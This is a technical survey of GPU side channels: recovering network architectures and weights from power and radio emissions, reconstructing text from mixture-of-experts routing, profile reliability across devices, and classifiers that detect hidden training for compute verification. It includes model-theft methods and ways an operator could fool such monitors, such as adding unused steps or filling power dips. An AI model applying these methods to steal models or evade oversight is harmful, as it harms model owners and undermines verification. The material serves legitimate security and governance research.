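The current in a GPU's power cable is harder to fake than telemetry, because changing it usually means changing what the GPU does. Researchers have used that current, and the fields around the chip, to recover a neural network's architecture (the type, size and order of its layers) and some of its weights. Others have recovered users' text, but so far only with spying software, not sensors. The architecture is the easiest to recover because each layer occupies the GPU for a noticeable time. Individual weights are harder to recover because each one affects only a small share of the multiplications in a layer.

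### Why layers appear as segments

A GPU runs a neural network as a series of steps. For example, a convolution is often followed by an activation function, a simple operation on each output such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recorded such steps with a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimetres from a GPU's power cable. The GPU's cores share the work of each step, and all must finish before the next step starts. The current drops sharply while they wait, which divides the recording into one segment per step.

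The signal within a segment indicates the type of step. Convolutions keep the arithmetic circuits busy, while activation functions mostly move numbers to and from memory, so the two draw different amounts of current and produce ripples with different spectra. The segment's length depends on the size of the step, provided there is enough work to occupy all the cores. Suppose a convolutional layer produces 200,704 outputs per image and each output takes 576 multiplications. A batch of 64 images then takes about 7.4 billion multiplications. A GPU that performs 10 trillion multiplications a second would finish in 0.74 milliseconds, and a sensor sampling 47,000 times a second would record about 35 readings in that time.

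A segment twice as long could mean twice as many outputs or twice as much work per output. The next segment, when the activation function runs, helps to distinguish the two because its length depends on the number of outputs and not on the work of computing them. The dimensions of neighbouring layers must also match, since one layer's output is the next one's input. Maia and colleagues therefore estimated each dimension separately, then searched for the closest set of whole numbers that made all the layers match.

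### Recovering the architecture from a cable or across a room

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna instead of a sensor on the cable. They tuned a radio receiver to 5 GHz, where the strength of the GPU's emissions varies with its activity, particularly its memory use. Both teams trained a neural network on recordings of known architectures and tested it on others.

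| | Maia and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | NVIDIA Titan V | Five NVIDIA consumer GPUs |
| Distance | Millimetres from the power cable | One metre from the computer |
| Readings per second used | 47,000 | 10,000 |
| Known beforehand | GPU model, software, size of the inputs | GPU model, software |
| Architectures tested | 64 | 260 |
| Share of the recording labelled correctly | 96.8% | 97.6% |
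| Average edit distance from the true sequence | 11.8% | 14% |
| Layer dimensions estimated correctly | 96–97% (convolutions) | 94.0% |

The share of the recording labelled correctly overstates both methods' accuracy, because long convolutions fill most of the time and the classifiers mainly confuse the short steps. On a combined measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1, Maia and colleagues' classifier scored 0.99 for convolutions but only 0.50 for average pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by averaging neighbouring values. Judged by edit distance, which counts every step equally, a recovered sequence of 100 steps would need about 12 to 14 corrections on average, but results varied widely between networks. Maia and colleagues recovered 40 of their 64 test sequences exactly. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the distance ranged from about 5 per cent for variants of AlexNet to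 20 per cent for ResNet-101, a much deeper image classifier.

Both teams also trained networks with the recovered architectures, and these performed about as well as the originals. Similar performance is weak evidence of an exact copy, because different architectures can perform equally well. Maia and colleagues' copies of AlexNet scored about 85 per cent on a standard image test, while the original scored less than 82 per cent, so the copies probably differed from it.

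Xiao and colleagues' receiver fits in a backpack. On one of the GPUs, an RTX 3060 Ti, their method labelled 86.7 per cent of the recording correctly from five metres, but only 42.3 per cent from seven metres. A concrete wall reduced accuracy only slightly, from 97.1 to 96.1 per cent.

Covering the huge number of possible architectures takes many training examples. Xiao and colleagues also used logs of GPU memory activity, which software can collect and label automatically. This activity rises and falls much like the radio emissions. They trained on logs from 2,300 architectures and then on emissions from only 260. When they trained on the emissions alone, average accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent.

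A cable sensor can't show where the result of each step goes. Maia and colleagues added convolutions and other steps whose results the network never used. Their classifier correctly recognised the added steps, but the reconstructed architecture was wrong. An operator could add unused steps to hide an architecture, though this would slow inference. Running one image at a time would also help hide it, because the GPU would finish each step too quickly to produce a clear segment.

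Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Xiao and colleagues reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model, with an average edit distance of 9.3 per cent. For larger language models such as Llama, they published only traces. They expect that a model split across several GPUs would require several antennas to separate the signals. *Energon* (2025) examines the power draw and temperature of GPUs running transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It compares the power traces of a small transformer and a convolutional network during a single inference. Temperature probably reveals less than power, because a chip's temperature changes much more slowly than the chip moves from one layer of the network to the next.

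In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used software on the same machine as the network instead of a sensor. RAPL, the processor's energy counter, gave them only 1,000 readings a second. They report high accuracy in recovering thousands of architectures, including the 152-layer ResNet, and similar results from changes in the processor's clock frequency. The networks ran on CPUs, not GPUs.

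### How the choice of experts reveals text

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same weights, so the pattern of computation reveals little about the words. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, which greatly reduces computation.

A small network called the router takes the list of numbers that represents the token in its context, scores each expert and picks those with the highest scores. The choice must depend on the input for experts to specialise in, say, medical language or computer code. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model, has 64 experts per layer and uses six for each token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six from 64, far more than the number of different tokens a model can produce.

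*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly the choice of experts depends on a prompt's subject. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 received significantly different numbers of tokens for prompts about the common cold than for prompts about haemophilia. Only 85 differed between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

When a mixture-of-experts model is running, an observer can learn less about the prompt than about the reply. During prefill, the model groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so the pattern of work shows only how many tokens each expert received. During decode, the model generates one token at a time, so an observer could in principle learn which experts each token of the reply used.

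Ding and colleagues ran their attack as a program on the same machine as the model, without a physical sensor. The machine had an AMD Threadripper processor and an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. The program read the GPU's performance counters and detected memory accesses through hardware it shared with the model. The attacker knew which model was running and had profiled it beforehand.

Given only the number of tokens each expert processed, a classifier picked the right illness out of 116 for 56.5 per cent of short, freely worded prompts. Random guessing would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. When the prompts followed a known template, accuracy rose to 99.9 per cent. Accuracy on the freely worded prompts was 9.5 per cent for TinyMixtral, which has only four large experts per layer, so models with many specialised experts seem to leak much more about their prompts.

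To reconstruct replies, the researchers first took the expert choices directly from the model's code and recovered more than 90 per cent of the tokens. They then used the spying program, which identified the choices on the GPU with 94.3 per cent accuracy, and report recovering 92.8 per cent of the tokens in complete attacks. Many mistakes were harmless, such as "home" for "house", but others changed the facts, as when one reconstructed reply dated an NVIDIA product to 1989 instead of 1999.

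Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, obtained a similar result for ordinary web text. They assumed the attacker already had the expert choices and only outlined how an attacker might obtain them, for example from a model spread over several machines. A simple network recovered 63.1 per cent of the tokens. A transformer that used the whole sequence of choices recovered 91.2 per cent in passages of 32 tokens. Adding noise to the choices reduced the accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction.

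Padding works better but requires sending more data. *CipherGenome* (2026) tests a mixture-of-experts model that processes DNA. A classifier given the number of tokens each expert received identified which of 16 genomes the input came from with 54.9 per cent accuracy. Padding the counts so that they revealed only one number per layer reduced accuracy to 8.9 per cent, close to the 6.25 per cent expected by chance, and increased the amount of data sent by 38 per cent. Removing the leak completely increased the amount of data sent to 2.71 times the original.

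It is uncertain whether a sensor on a power cable could recover expert choices. During decode, each chosen expert does about the same amount of work, so the current may be nearly the same whichever experts are chosen. Ding and colleagues identified the experts in this phase by where the experts' weights were stored in memory, which a sensor on the cable cannot measure. The token counts for each expert during prefill seem easier to recover, since an expert that receives more tokens takes longer. But a busy service processes many users' prompts together, so the counts would describe the whole batch.

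An observer can at least measure the length of a language model's reply from a chip's emissions. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) pointed an antenna at an NVIDIA RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. The model's pass for each new token was clearly visible in the signal, so an observer could count the tokens.

### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

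To recover a weight, an observer needs a signal that changes with the numbers in a calculation. Maia and colleagues found that the signal from the power cable varied with the kind of operation but not noticeably with the values. A cable sensor like theirs could therefore reveal a network's architecture, but probably not its weights. Most attacks on weights instead use a probe directly above the chip.

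These attacks rely on correlation power analysis, which researchers originally developed to break ciphers. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records the emissions. For every possible value of a weight, they calculate how many bits the chip would switch for each input, and check which prediction best matches the recordings. They measure the match with the correlation coefficient:

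ρ = cov(h, t) / (σ_h · σ_t)

Here h is the predicted activity and t is the measured signal at one moment in the calculation. The covariance, cov(h, t), measures how the two vary together across the inputs, and σ_h and σ_t measure how much each varies by itself. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and a correlation near 0 means no relationship.

Suppose a chip multiplies its input by a secret weight, and its emissions are stronger when the product contains more 1s in binary. The attacker tries four inputs and compares two guesses:

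| Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s in the product if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1s in the product if the weight is 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Measured signal | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The correlation is 0.99 for a weight of 3 and −0.04 for a weight of 5, so 3 is much more likely. But a weight of 6 would fit exactly as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits to the left. Attackers therefore usually predict how a running total changes as the chip adds each product to it. Real signals are much noisier than in this example, so attackers may need millions of recordings.

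### Weights recovered so far

*CSI Neural Network* reports recovering a small fully connected network's weights, activation functions and number of neurons in each layer. Once the researchers knew the architecture, they could also recover the network's input from a single measurement. The network ran on a microcontroller, which performs few operations at once, so each multiplication stands out more clearly than on a GPU.

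In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath and several of the researchers who later worked on *Kraken* extended the attack to a GPU. They targeted convolutional networks on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, they knew the architecture, chose the inputs and recorded about 15 million traces over 10 days with a probe close to the GPU.

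*Kraken* targeted tensor cores, the circuits that modern GPUs use for most matrix multiplication. The researchers attacked a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, running a network with two convolutional layers. They again knew the architecture and chose the inputs, and they recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. This took 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average, compared with millions in the earlier attack.

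Much of this improvement came from better predictions of the chip's activity. A tensor core multiplies the same weight by several inputs at once, 16 in this case. *BarraCUDA* predicted the activity of one of these calculations and treated the others as noise, while Horvath and colleagues predicted the total activity of all 16. The chip also reuses the same weight at later moments, and combining three of these moments revealed one of the weights after about 10,000 traces.

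The same team tested whether weights also affect emissions measured from further away. They placed an antenna one metre from the RTX 4090, behind a sheet of glass, and tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in Llama's first layer. Each result in this layer is a sum of eight products, and the researchers assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The emissions therefore carry some information about the weights, but Horvath and colleagues say the attack is not yet practical.

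### From hundreds of weights to billions

The 288 weights in the *Kraken* experiment each had 256 possible values, so the researchers had to test about 74,000 guesses. Each result on that chip depended on four weights, and the number of guesses was this small only because the researchers could set three of the inputs to zero, leaving one weight to guess at a time.

This trick does not work on a language model, because the user supplies words, which the model converts into fixed lists of numbers. Without it, an attacker targeting the RTX 4090 would have to guess each weight together with the sum of the other seven products. That sum is a 32-bit number, so there are about 22 trillion combinations per weight. A computer testing a trillion combinations a second would need about 700 years to get through them all for a billion weights. Even this estimate assumes that the attacker can hold the other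 seven products constant, which Horvath and colleagues consider impractical for language models. They think an attacker would instead have to measure individual multiplications inside the tensor cores, and they have not worked out exactly how those circuits add up the products.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because correlation analysis needs known inputs, and the inputs to the second layer are the outputs of the first. An attacker therefore has to recover the first layer accurately before starting on the second, and errors can build up from layer to layer.

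Physical access is also harder on a large GPU. The Jetson's chip is exposed, but to place a probe on a high-end chip, an attacker would normally have to remove the heat sink, and the GPU could then overheat and shut down. The Jetson also had only eight active processing blocks. All eight leaked some weights, but not every block leaked all of them. A data-centre GPU has more than a hundred such blocks, and a large model may run on several GPUs.

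However, a thief may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt an open model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. A thief who already has the open model needs only the adapters, but even this one has more than 200 times as many weights as Horvath and colleagues recovered from the Jetson.

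## How reliable are the readings across devices, days and loads?

Researchers often profile and test a side channel on the same chip under the same conditions, but a verifier would usually have to profile one machine and monitor another, perhaps months later. Random noise limits accuracy in both cases. An observer can overcome it by recording more traces, but this does not help if the monitored machine's signal differs systematically from the profiled machine's.

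### Noise and the number of traces

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the part of a measurement that interests the observer with everything else. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) gives it as

SNR = Var(signal) / Var(noise)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. The noise includes both electronic noise and the current of every circuit the observer is not studying. If the observer's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the noise-free signal, their correlation with the measured signal is

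ρ_measured = ρ / √(1 + 1/SNR)

At an SNR of 0.01, even a perfect prediction (ρ = 1) has a measured correlation of only about 0.1.

Wrong guesses also produce small correlations by chance, and the observer needs enough traces to tell these from the real one. The usual estimate comes from Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*. It uses the quantity ½ ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)), whose measured values have a variance of about 1/(N − 3), where N is the number of traces. If a wrong guess has a true correlation of zero, the difference between the right guess and the wrong one has a variance of 2/(N − 3). Requiring that difference to be z standard deviations above zero gives

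N ≈ 3 + 8(z / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)))²

Here ρ is the measured correlation, already weakened by noise. With z = 3.72, the right guess beats any particular wrong guess 99.99 per cent of the time. This takes about 2,750 traces if ρ is 0.1 and about 277,000, roughly a hundred times as many, if ρ is 0.01.

*Distribution of Signal to Noise Ratio and Application to Leakage Detection* (Des Noes, 2024) tested a closely related formula for the number of traces needed to detect that a chip leaks at all. For a public set of recordings of a chip running a cipher, the formula predicted 1,523 traces, and detection took 1,400 in the experiment.

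Such formulas assume that the right answer fits the traces best on average. Nouraniboosjin and Ganji (2026), in *How Many Traces Suffice?*, point out that researchers still mostly find the number of traces they need by experiment, and that this does not explain when extra traces cannot help. A profile from the wrong device can make a wrong answer fit best, however many traces the observer records.

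### Another copy of the same chip

Every trace combines the signal with the physical response of the hardware that produced and measured it. Testing on the same device that was profiled can therefore overestimate accuracy by a factor of ten, according to *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026).

In *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack*, Golder, Das and colleagues (2019) tested how well an attack trained on some devices works on others, using 30 microcontrollers of one model from two production batches. They trained a neural network on four of them to read one byte of an encryption key from a single power trace. On some of the other devices, the network was right only about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for random guessing. These devices came from both the training devices' batch and the other batch.

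Golder and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the traces before training on several devices. Average accuracy over all 30 devices was 99.43 per cent, and the lowest was 89.21 per cent. Their earlier study, X-DeepSCA, had used a small sample of devices from one batch, and they call its accuracy "very optimistic".

*s-MDM* (Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin, 2026) compared four nominally identical boards with a 32-bit microcontroller. The highest SNR on each board ranged from 0.077 to 0.260, though the electromagnetic probe's placement may explain part of this range. By the formulas above, an observer with perfect predictions would need about 370 traces from the board with the lowest SNR and about 120 from the board with the highest.

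They profiled one or more boards and attacked the fourth. They also attacked a board of a different design, the Piñata. The last column below gives the rank of the correct key value, averaged over three repetitions, where 0 is the top rank and random guessing would average 127.5.

| Devices used for profiling | Traces needed on the fourth board | Average rank on the Piñata |
|---|---|---|
| One board | Not recovered | 17 to 36 |
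| Two boards | 586 | 1 to 235 |
| Three boards | 109 | 146 to 244 |
| Two boards and synthetic variations | Not recovered | 0.4 to 3.3 |

Adding a third board considerably improved results on the fourth, but the two had similar SNRs, so some of the improvement may come from that similarity rather than from having more boards.

The Piñata had by far the clearest signal, with an SNR of 2.796, yet the profile from three boards did worse than guessing. A strong signal doesn't help if the profile links its features to the wrong values. The researchers also measured the Piñata's power directly instead of with an electromagnetic probe, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the board from that of the sensor.

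To make the synthetic variations, Sayadi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate the part of each trace that depends on the data from the part typical of the board. They then combined the data-dependent part with many invented board characteristics. The method worked on the Piñata without using any of its traces in training, but training on real boards worked better for attacking another copy of the same design. The test included only one unfamiliar design, so it is hard to know how widely the method would work.

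### Moving the probe

A near-field probe picks up different circuits if it moves by a fraction of a millimetre. In *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026) tested a profile from one laboratory on another copy of the chip at a second laboratory. The laboratories, in Munich and Zurich, used the same type of probe but otherwise separate equipment, and the Zurich team positioned its probe by eye from a photograph. At first one laboratory unknowingly used a slightly different version of the chip, and the researchers confirmed that the two versions behaved differently.

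They took measurements on a grid of points half a millimetre apart and trained one neural network on data from all the points with a detectable signal. They trained another only at the point with the strongest signal, using about five times as much data. The single-point network was more accurate if the probe stayed exactly at that point, but less accurate everywhere else. On the other laboratory's chip, the single-point network found a significant signal at only one point of the grid, and the network trained at many points did clearly better.

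The improvement was less consistent on public recordings of two other pairs of chips. On an 8-bit microcontroller, training at four positions instead of one improved the correct value's average rank on the second chip from 68 to 17.8. Guessing would again give 127.5. On a 32-bit microcontroller, the best improvement was from 91 to 70.5. When the researchers limited the training data, two of the combinations they tried on that chip did no better than guessing.

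The team also attacked a chip with a dedicated encryption circuit, which leaked much less. Using a profile from another copy of the chip, they could not recover the whole key from 128,000 traces at any position on their first grid.

### Correcting for the differences

Normalisation removes simple differences between devices, such as one sensor reading 10 per cent higher than another throughout. A common version subtracts the average from the readings and divides the result by their standard deviation. Bursztein and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which this method made template attacks significantly more effective on other copies of a 16-bit microcontroller.

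This kind of normalisation cannot correct differences in timing. Golder and colleagues used dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses parts of one trace until it lines up with another. On traces misaligned by up to 50 samples, this method combined with principal component analysis was at least 10.97 per cent more accurate than a convolutional neural network.

Domain adaptation uses traces from the target device to adjust a classifier trained on another device, so that the same activity produces similar features on that device and the target. The observer doesn't need to know what the target was doing when they recorded these traces. A thief may not be able to collect them in advance, but a verifier could with the operator's permission. However, the operator could then distort the adjustment by running unusual work during the recording.

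A related approach removes features that identify a particular board. Sayadi and colleagues used this in their system, but leaving it out made no measurable difference on the Piñata. Leaving out the variety of invented board characteristics raised the average rank of the correct value to 7.4.

How much correction is needed seems to depend on the target. Bursztein and colleagues describe a study that identified which of ten activities an iPhone was running. The classifier had to be adapted because phones of the same model differed. They also describe a successful transfer between chips running the RSA cipher, although Golder and colleagues note that a study of this kind used only three smart cards. Transfer between GPU models is likely to be harder, since the chip, circuit board and power supply can all differ.

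### Temperature, age, other programs and updates

A signal can also change on the machine the observer profiled. The idle A100, for example, drew more power just after heavy work than when cold, because leakage current rises with temperature. Subtracting the average removes a steady rise like this, but heat can also make a chip lower its clock frequency, which stretches the trace. The REMOTE detector's correction for clock drift addresses the same problem.

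Transistors also become slower over years of use. The cross-device studies above compare different boards rather than the same board at different ages, so they do not show how long a profile stays valid. A GPU's readings may no longer match a reference recorded even a few days earlier.

Other activity on the same power supply adds noise. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) models a chip with many multiplication units, where an attacker predicts the power of one and treats the rest as noise. If the power of M units fluctuates equally and independently, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/(M − 1), and even a perfect prediction has a correlation of only 1/√M with the measured total. The attacker would need about 2,750 traces with 100 units and 277,000 with 10,000, by Mangard's estimate.

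Interference from another program can be harder to handle than this model suggests, because it is not random. A loop in that program adds its own peaks to the spectrum, and averaging does not remove them. The pump in the pharmaceutical compounder may have caused many of WattsUpDoc's false alarms in a similar way.

A software update can invalidate a profile, and Vedros and colleagues point out that even simple embedded programs may have hundreds or thousands of paths to record again. Updates can also change how a chip reports its own power, as has happened on NVIDIA GPUs.

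### What built-in power meters miss

Most modern NVIDIA GPUs measure their power with small shunt resistors on the circuit board. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied the readings on more than 70 GPUs, from old models to the H100. They ran a program that switched between high and low power at set intervals. On the GPUs they could physically access, they compared the readings with an external meter that took 5,000 samples a second.

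For most of these GPUs, the readings were within 5 per cent of the actual power. NVIDIA claimed in its documentation that they were accurate to within 5 watts, but a 5 per cent error at 700 watts, the maximum for some H100s, is 35 watts. Each GPU's error was almost exactly proportional to its power, so comparing two programs on one GPU is more reliable than comparing two GPUs.

Timing is a bigger problem. On the A100 and H100, the most detailed reading averages 25 milliseconds of activity and updates every 100 milliseconds, so the meter misses 75 per cent of the running time. Across repeated runs of the same short program on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The H100's default reading is an average over the previous second, so after a sudden change in load it takes a full second to reach the new level.

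Driver updates have changed these settings. On several GPU models, the standard reading was a one-second average until March 2023. One driver version then shortened the window to 100 milliseconds, and later versions restored the one-second average but offered the 100-millisecond average as an option. A classifier trained on readings from one version could fail on another even if the GPU drew the same power.

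Averaging can erase a repeating signal completely. With a one-second averaging window, a training step that takes half a second produces a flat reading, because every window contains two whole steps. If the step takes 0.7 seconds, only about a fifth of its basic rise and fall remains. On an RTX 3090 that averaged over 100 milliseconds, Yang and colleagues found that the reading stayed halfway between the high and low levels when the load repeated every 100 milliseconds.

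A meter that samples 25 milliseconds in every 100 can miss a dip shorter than 75 milliseconds, because the dip can fall entirely between two measurements. Over a job that runs for hours, the meter has many chances to measure each part of the step, unless the steps are synchronized with its sampling cycle. From these measurements, the verifier could estimate how often power is low, but would find it harder to tell when in each step the dips occur.

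*PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that researchers studying GPU efficiency have had to make their programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough readings. Yang and colleagues found that inserting 25-millisecond pauses between repetitions on the A100 reduced the standard deviation of the error in measured energy from as much as 30 per cent to below 5 per cent. A verifier could not insert such pauses into an operator's job without interrupting it.

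### Hiding and masking

For more than two decades, designers of cryptographic chips have tried to stop these signals from revealing keys. Their defences are either masking, which randomises the data inside the chip, or hiding, which makes the power draw depend less on the data. Sanjaya and colleagues list masking as a change to the algorithm, and balanced logic and added noise as changes to the hardware.

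Suppose a chip processes the secret byte 10110010. With masking, it generates a random byte, such as 01101100, and flips each bit of the secret where the random byte has a 1. It then works on the result, 11011110, and keeps the random byte separately. Because the chip generates a new random byte each time, neither value is correlated with the secret.

An attacker can still combine measurements of both values, but this also combines their noise. When the SNR is low, the number of traces needed grows roughly with the square of 1/SNR instead of with 1/SNR. At an SNR of 0.01, that means about a hundred times as many traces. The individual masked values still leak, and des Noes measured an SNR of 0.044 for one in a masked cipher. Golder and colleagues note that neural networks have succeeded against masked chips.

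Masking requires extra computation and a supply of random numbers. If a chip splits each value into three parts instead of two, multiplying two values takes nine partial multiplications instead of four, because each part of one value must be multiplied by each part of the other.

Balanced logic is a form of hiding. It can represent 0 as the pair 01 and 1 as the pair 10, so the number of 1s never changes. *Formally Proved Security of Assembly Code Against Power Analysis* (2015) tested this in software. An ordinary attack broke the unprotected cipher with about 400 traces but failed on the balanced version with 100,000. The protection therefore increased the number of traces needed at least 250-fold, which corresponds to about one-sixteenth of the signal amplitude. In a circuit, balanced logic needs two wires for every bit, and small differences between the wires still leak some information.

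Shuffling, another form of hiding, runs independent operations in a random order. If the operation of interest can occur at any of 16 moments, an attacker who watches one moment sees it only a sixteenth of the time. The correlation falls by a factor of 16, so the attack needs about 256 times as many traces. Adding up the signal over all 16 moments reduces that number. *Practical Evaluation of DPA Countermeasures on Reconfigurable Hardware* (Moradi, Mischke and Paar, 2011) tested masking, shuffling and added noise on a reconfigurable chip and found that attacks needed more traces.

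Masking would do little to disguise the kind of job a chip is running, because it changes the data but not the timing of the program's steps. An operator who wanted to conceal training would need a form of hiding, such as filling the dips in power with useless work. This would use extra electricity, and extra computing time if it delayed the real job.

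## Can a sensor on one GPU tell training from inference?

Telling training from inference takes much less detail than recovering a network's layers or weights. Two studies published in 2026 tested classifiers for this on real GPUs, one using a coil around the power cable and the other using the GPU's own telemetry. The classifiers were right about 97 and 98 per cent of the time, but more than half of the recordings in both datasets came from training. Where training is rare, most of the alarms from a classifier with similar error rates could be false.

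### What training adds to the signal

The backward pass, which only training needs, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. An observer can't apply this ratio directly, because a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the GPU is processing. A GPU running inference may draw as much power as one that is training if it processes three times as many tokens.

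The weight update is easier to recognise because it keeps the GPU's memory busy while the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and the optimizer stores two running averages for each weight, with every number taking two bytes. For each weight, the GPU reads four numbers (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes back three. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for the whole model. At a memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes a second, the transfer takes about 23 milliseconds.

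The forward and backward passes are limited mainly by arithmetic. Together they take about six operations per weight for each token, so a batch of 4,096 tokens needs about 200 trillion operations. At 500 trillion operations a second, this takes 0.4 seconds. The update would appear as a dip in power that lasts about a twentieth of the training step and repeats 2.4 times a second.

An average over the whole step hides this pattern. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether they could recognise training by its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran on an NVIDIA H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, but decode had a much lower intensity.

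### A coil on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the current in one H200's power cable, at about 10 million samples a second. They used 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. For each model, they recorded ten runs of inference and ten of each of three types of training. One type updated all the weights, another used LoRA, and the third accumulated gradients over several passes before each update. This gave 170 recordings of inference and 510 of training.

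The other 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI workloads. One was the idle GPU, and the rest were single operations such as sorting, copying data and generating random numbers. AI models also use some of these operations, such as matrix multiplication. None of the workloads was a complete program like a climate simulation or a video game, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the classifier would label those.

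The researchers reduced each recording to 30 features, none of which depends on the overall strength of the current. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, including the share of the signal's power in each of 14 frequency bands. The other eight describe how the signal's strength rises and falls, including how often the pattern repeats and how much of the time the signal is quiet.

They then trained two random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a recording's features to reach an answer, and the forest outputs the most common answer. The first forest predicts whether a recording comes from AI work, and the second predicts whether that work is training or inference.

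To test the forests on unfamiliar models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every group. The classifier labelled 96.6 per cent of recordings correctly. Labelling everything as training would have been right 54.8 per cent of the time. They also report an F1 score of 0.955, where F1 for each class is

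F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and the published score is the plain average over the three classes. The score therefore gives inference as much weight as training, although training has three times as many recordings.

Each model used the same batch size for inference as for ordinary training, so the classifier could not identify training simply by a larger batch size.

Most of the sampling rate turned out to be unnecessary. Frequencies above 20 kHz contributed less than 1.5 per cent of the signal's power in every phase of training and in inference, and the phases differed most below 200 Hz. When the researchers thinned out their recordings, the classifier lost little accuracy:

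| Samples per second | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 610,000 | 96.8% | 0.959 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

The lowest sampling rate is below that of an ordinary sound card. Accuracy was higher at 38,000 samples a second than at 76,000, so differences of two or three percentage points between rows may be due to chance. A verifier who recorded at a low rate from the start would need a filter to prevent aliasing, which affected Kimpson's idle readings.

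The main weakness is that Gargiulo and Kulp tested inference using only forward passes like those of prefill, and the models never generated any text. A real service spends much of its time in decode, when the GPU waits for memory as it does during the weight update. A server that alternates between prefill and decode might therefore produce dips too, and the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier could tell them from the dips caused by weight updates.

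Recording length also matters. The researchers chose their settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. If a larger job took ten seconds per step, about half of five-second recordings would contain no update, and a verifier would need longer recordings.

### Nine readings every second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine telemetry readings once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Taking these readings did not measurably slow the monitored job.

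Their collection is much more varied than Gargiulo and Kulp's. It contains 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The runs total about 117 GPU-hours and cover nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The largest training jobs involved language models with 70 billion weights, on servers with up to eight GPUs.

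The researchers divided the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Most are simple statistics, such as the average power or the spread in memory use, while others describe changes over time, such as how quickly memory use levels off at the start of a job. A random forest of 400 trees then labelled each window as training or not. Per window, its accuracy was 98.2 per cent, its detection rate 98.9 per cent and its false-alarm rate 3.06 per cent. A logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, was 89.8 per cent accurate. Much of the information must therefore lie in how the features combine.

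With one reading a second, the classifier can't follow a cycle that repeats 2.4 times a second, so it must rely on slower signals, such as memory use and how steady the power is. Accuracy was still 98.15 per cent with five-second windows, which contain only about five readings of each counter. This suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the levels of the readings, perhaps more than on their rhythm.

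Absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed can mislead a classifier if, for example, the training runs in a collection involve smaller models than the inference runs. Rahman and Tajdari partly addressed this by adding inference runs with language models of matching size. They also describe a two-stage version for practical use. The first stage uses all the features to decide whether the work is machine learning, and the second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels.

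The 98.2 per cent figure is for new runs, but the training data could include other runs of the same program. In a harder test, the researchers left out one ordinary program at a time, and a classifier trained on the remaining ordinary programs was right 97.6 per cent of the time on average. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the collection has no example of a server answering many users at once. Such servers will probably be among the most common sources of false alarms, since they run much of the world's inference and their load changes constantly.

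### Other GPUs and other kinds of training

When Rahman and Tajdari trained classifiers on one type of data-centre GPU and tested them on another, accuracy was consistently above 90 per cent, but classifiers trained on a consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs. One likely reason is the difference in size between the cards. The laptop GPU has 6 GB of memory and the B200 has 192 GB, so an amount of memory use that suggests training on one may not suggest it on the other.

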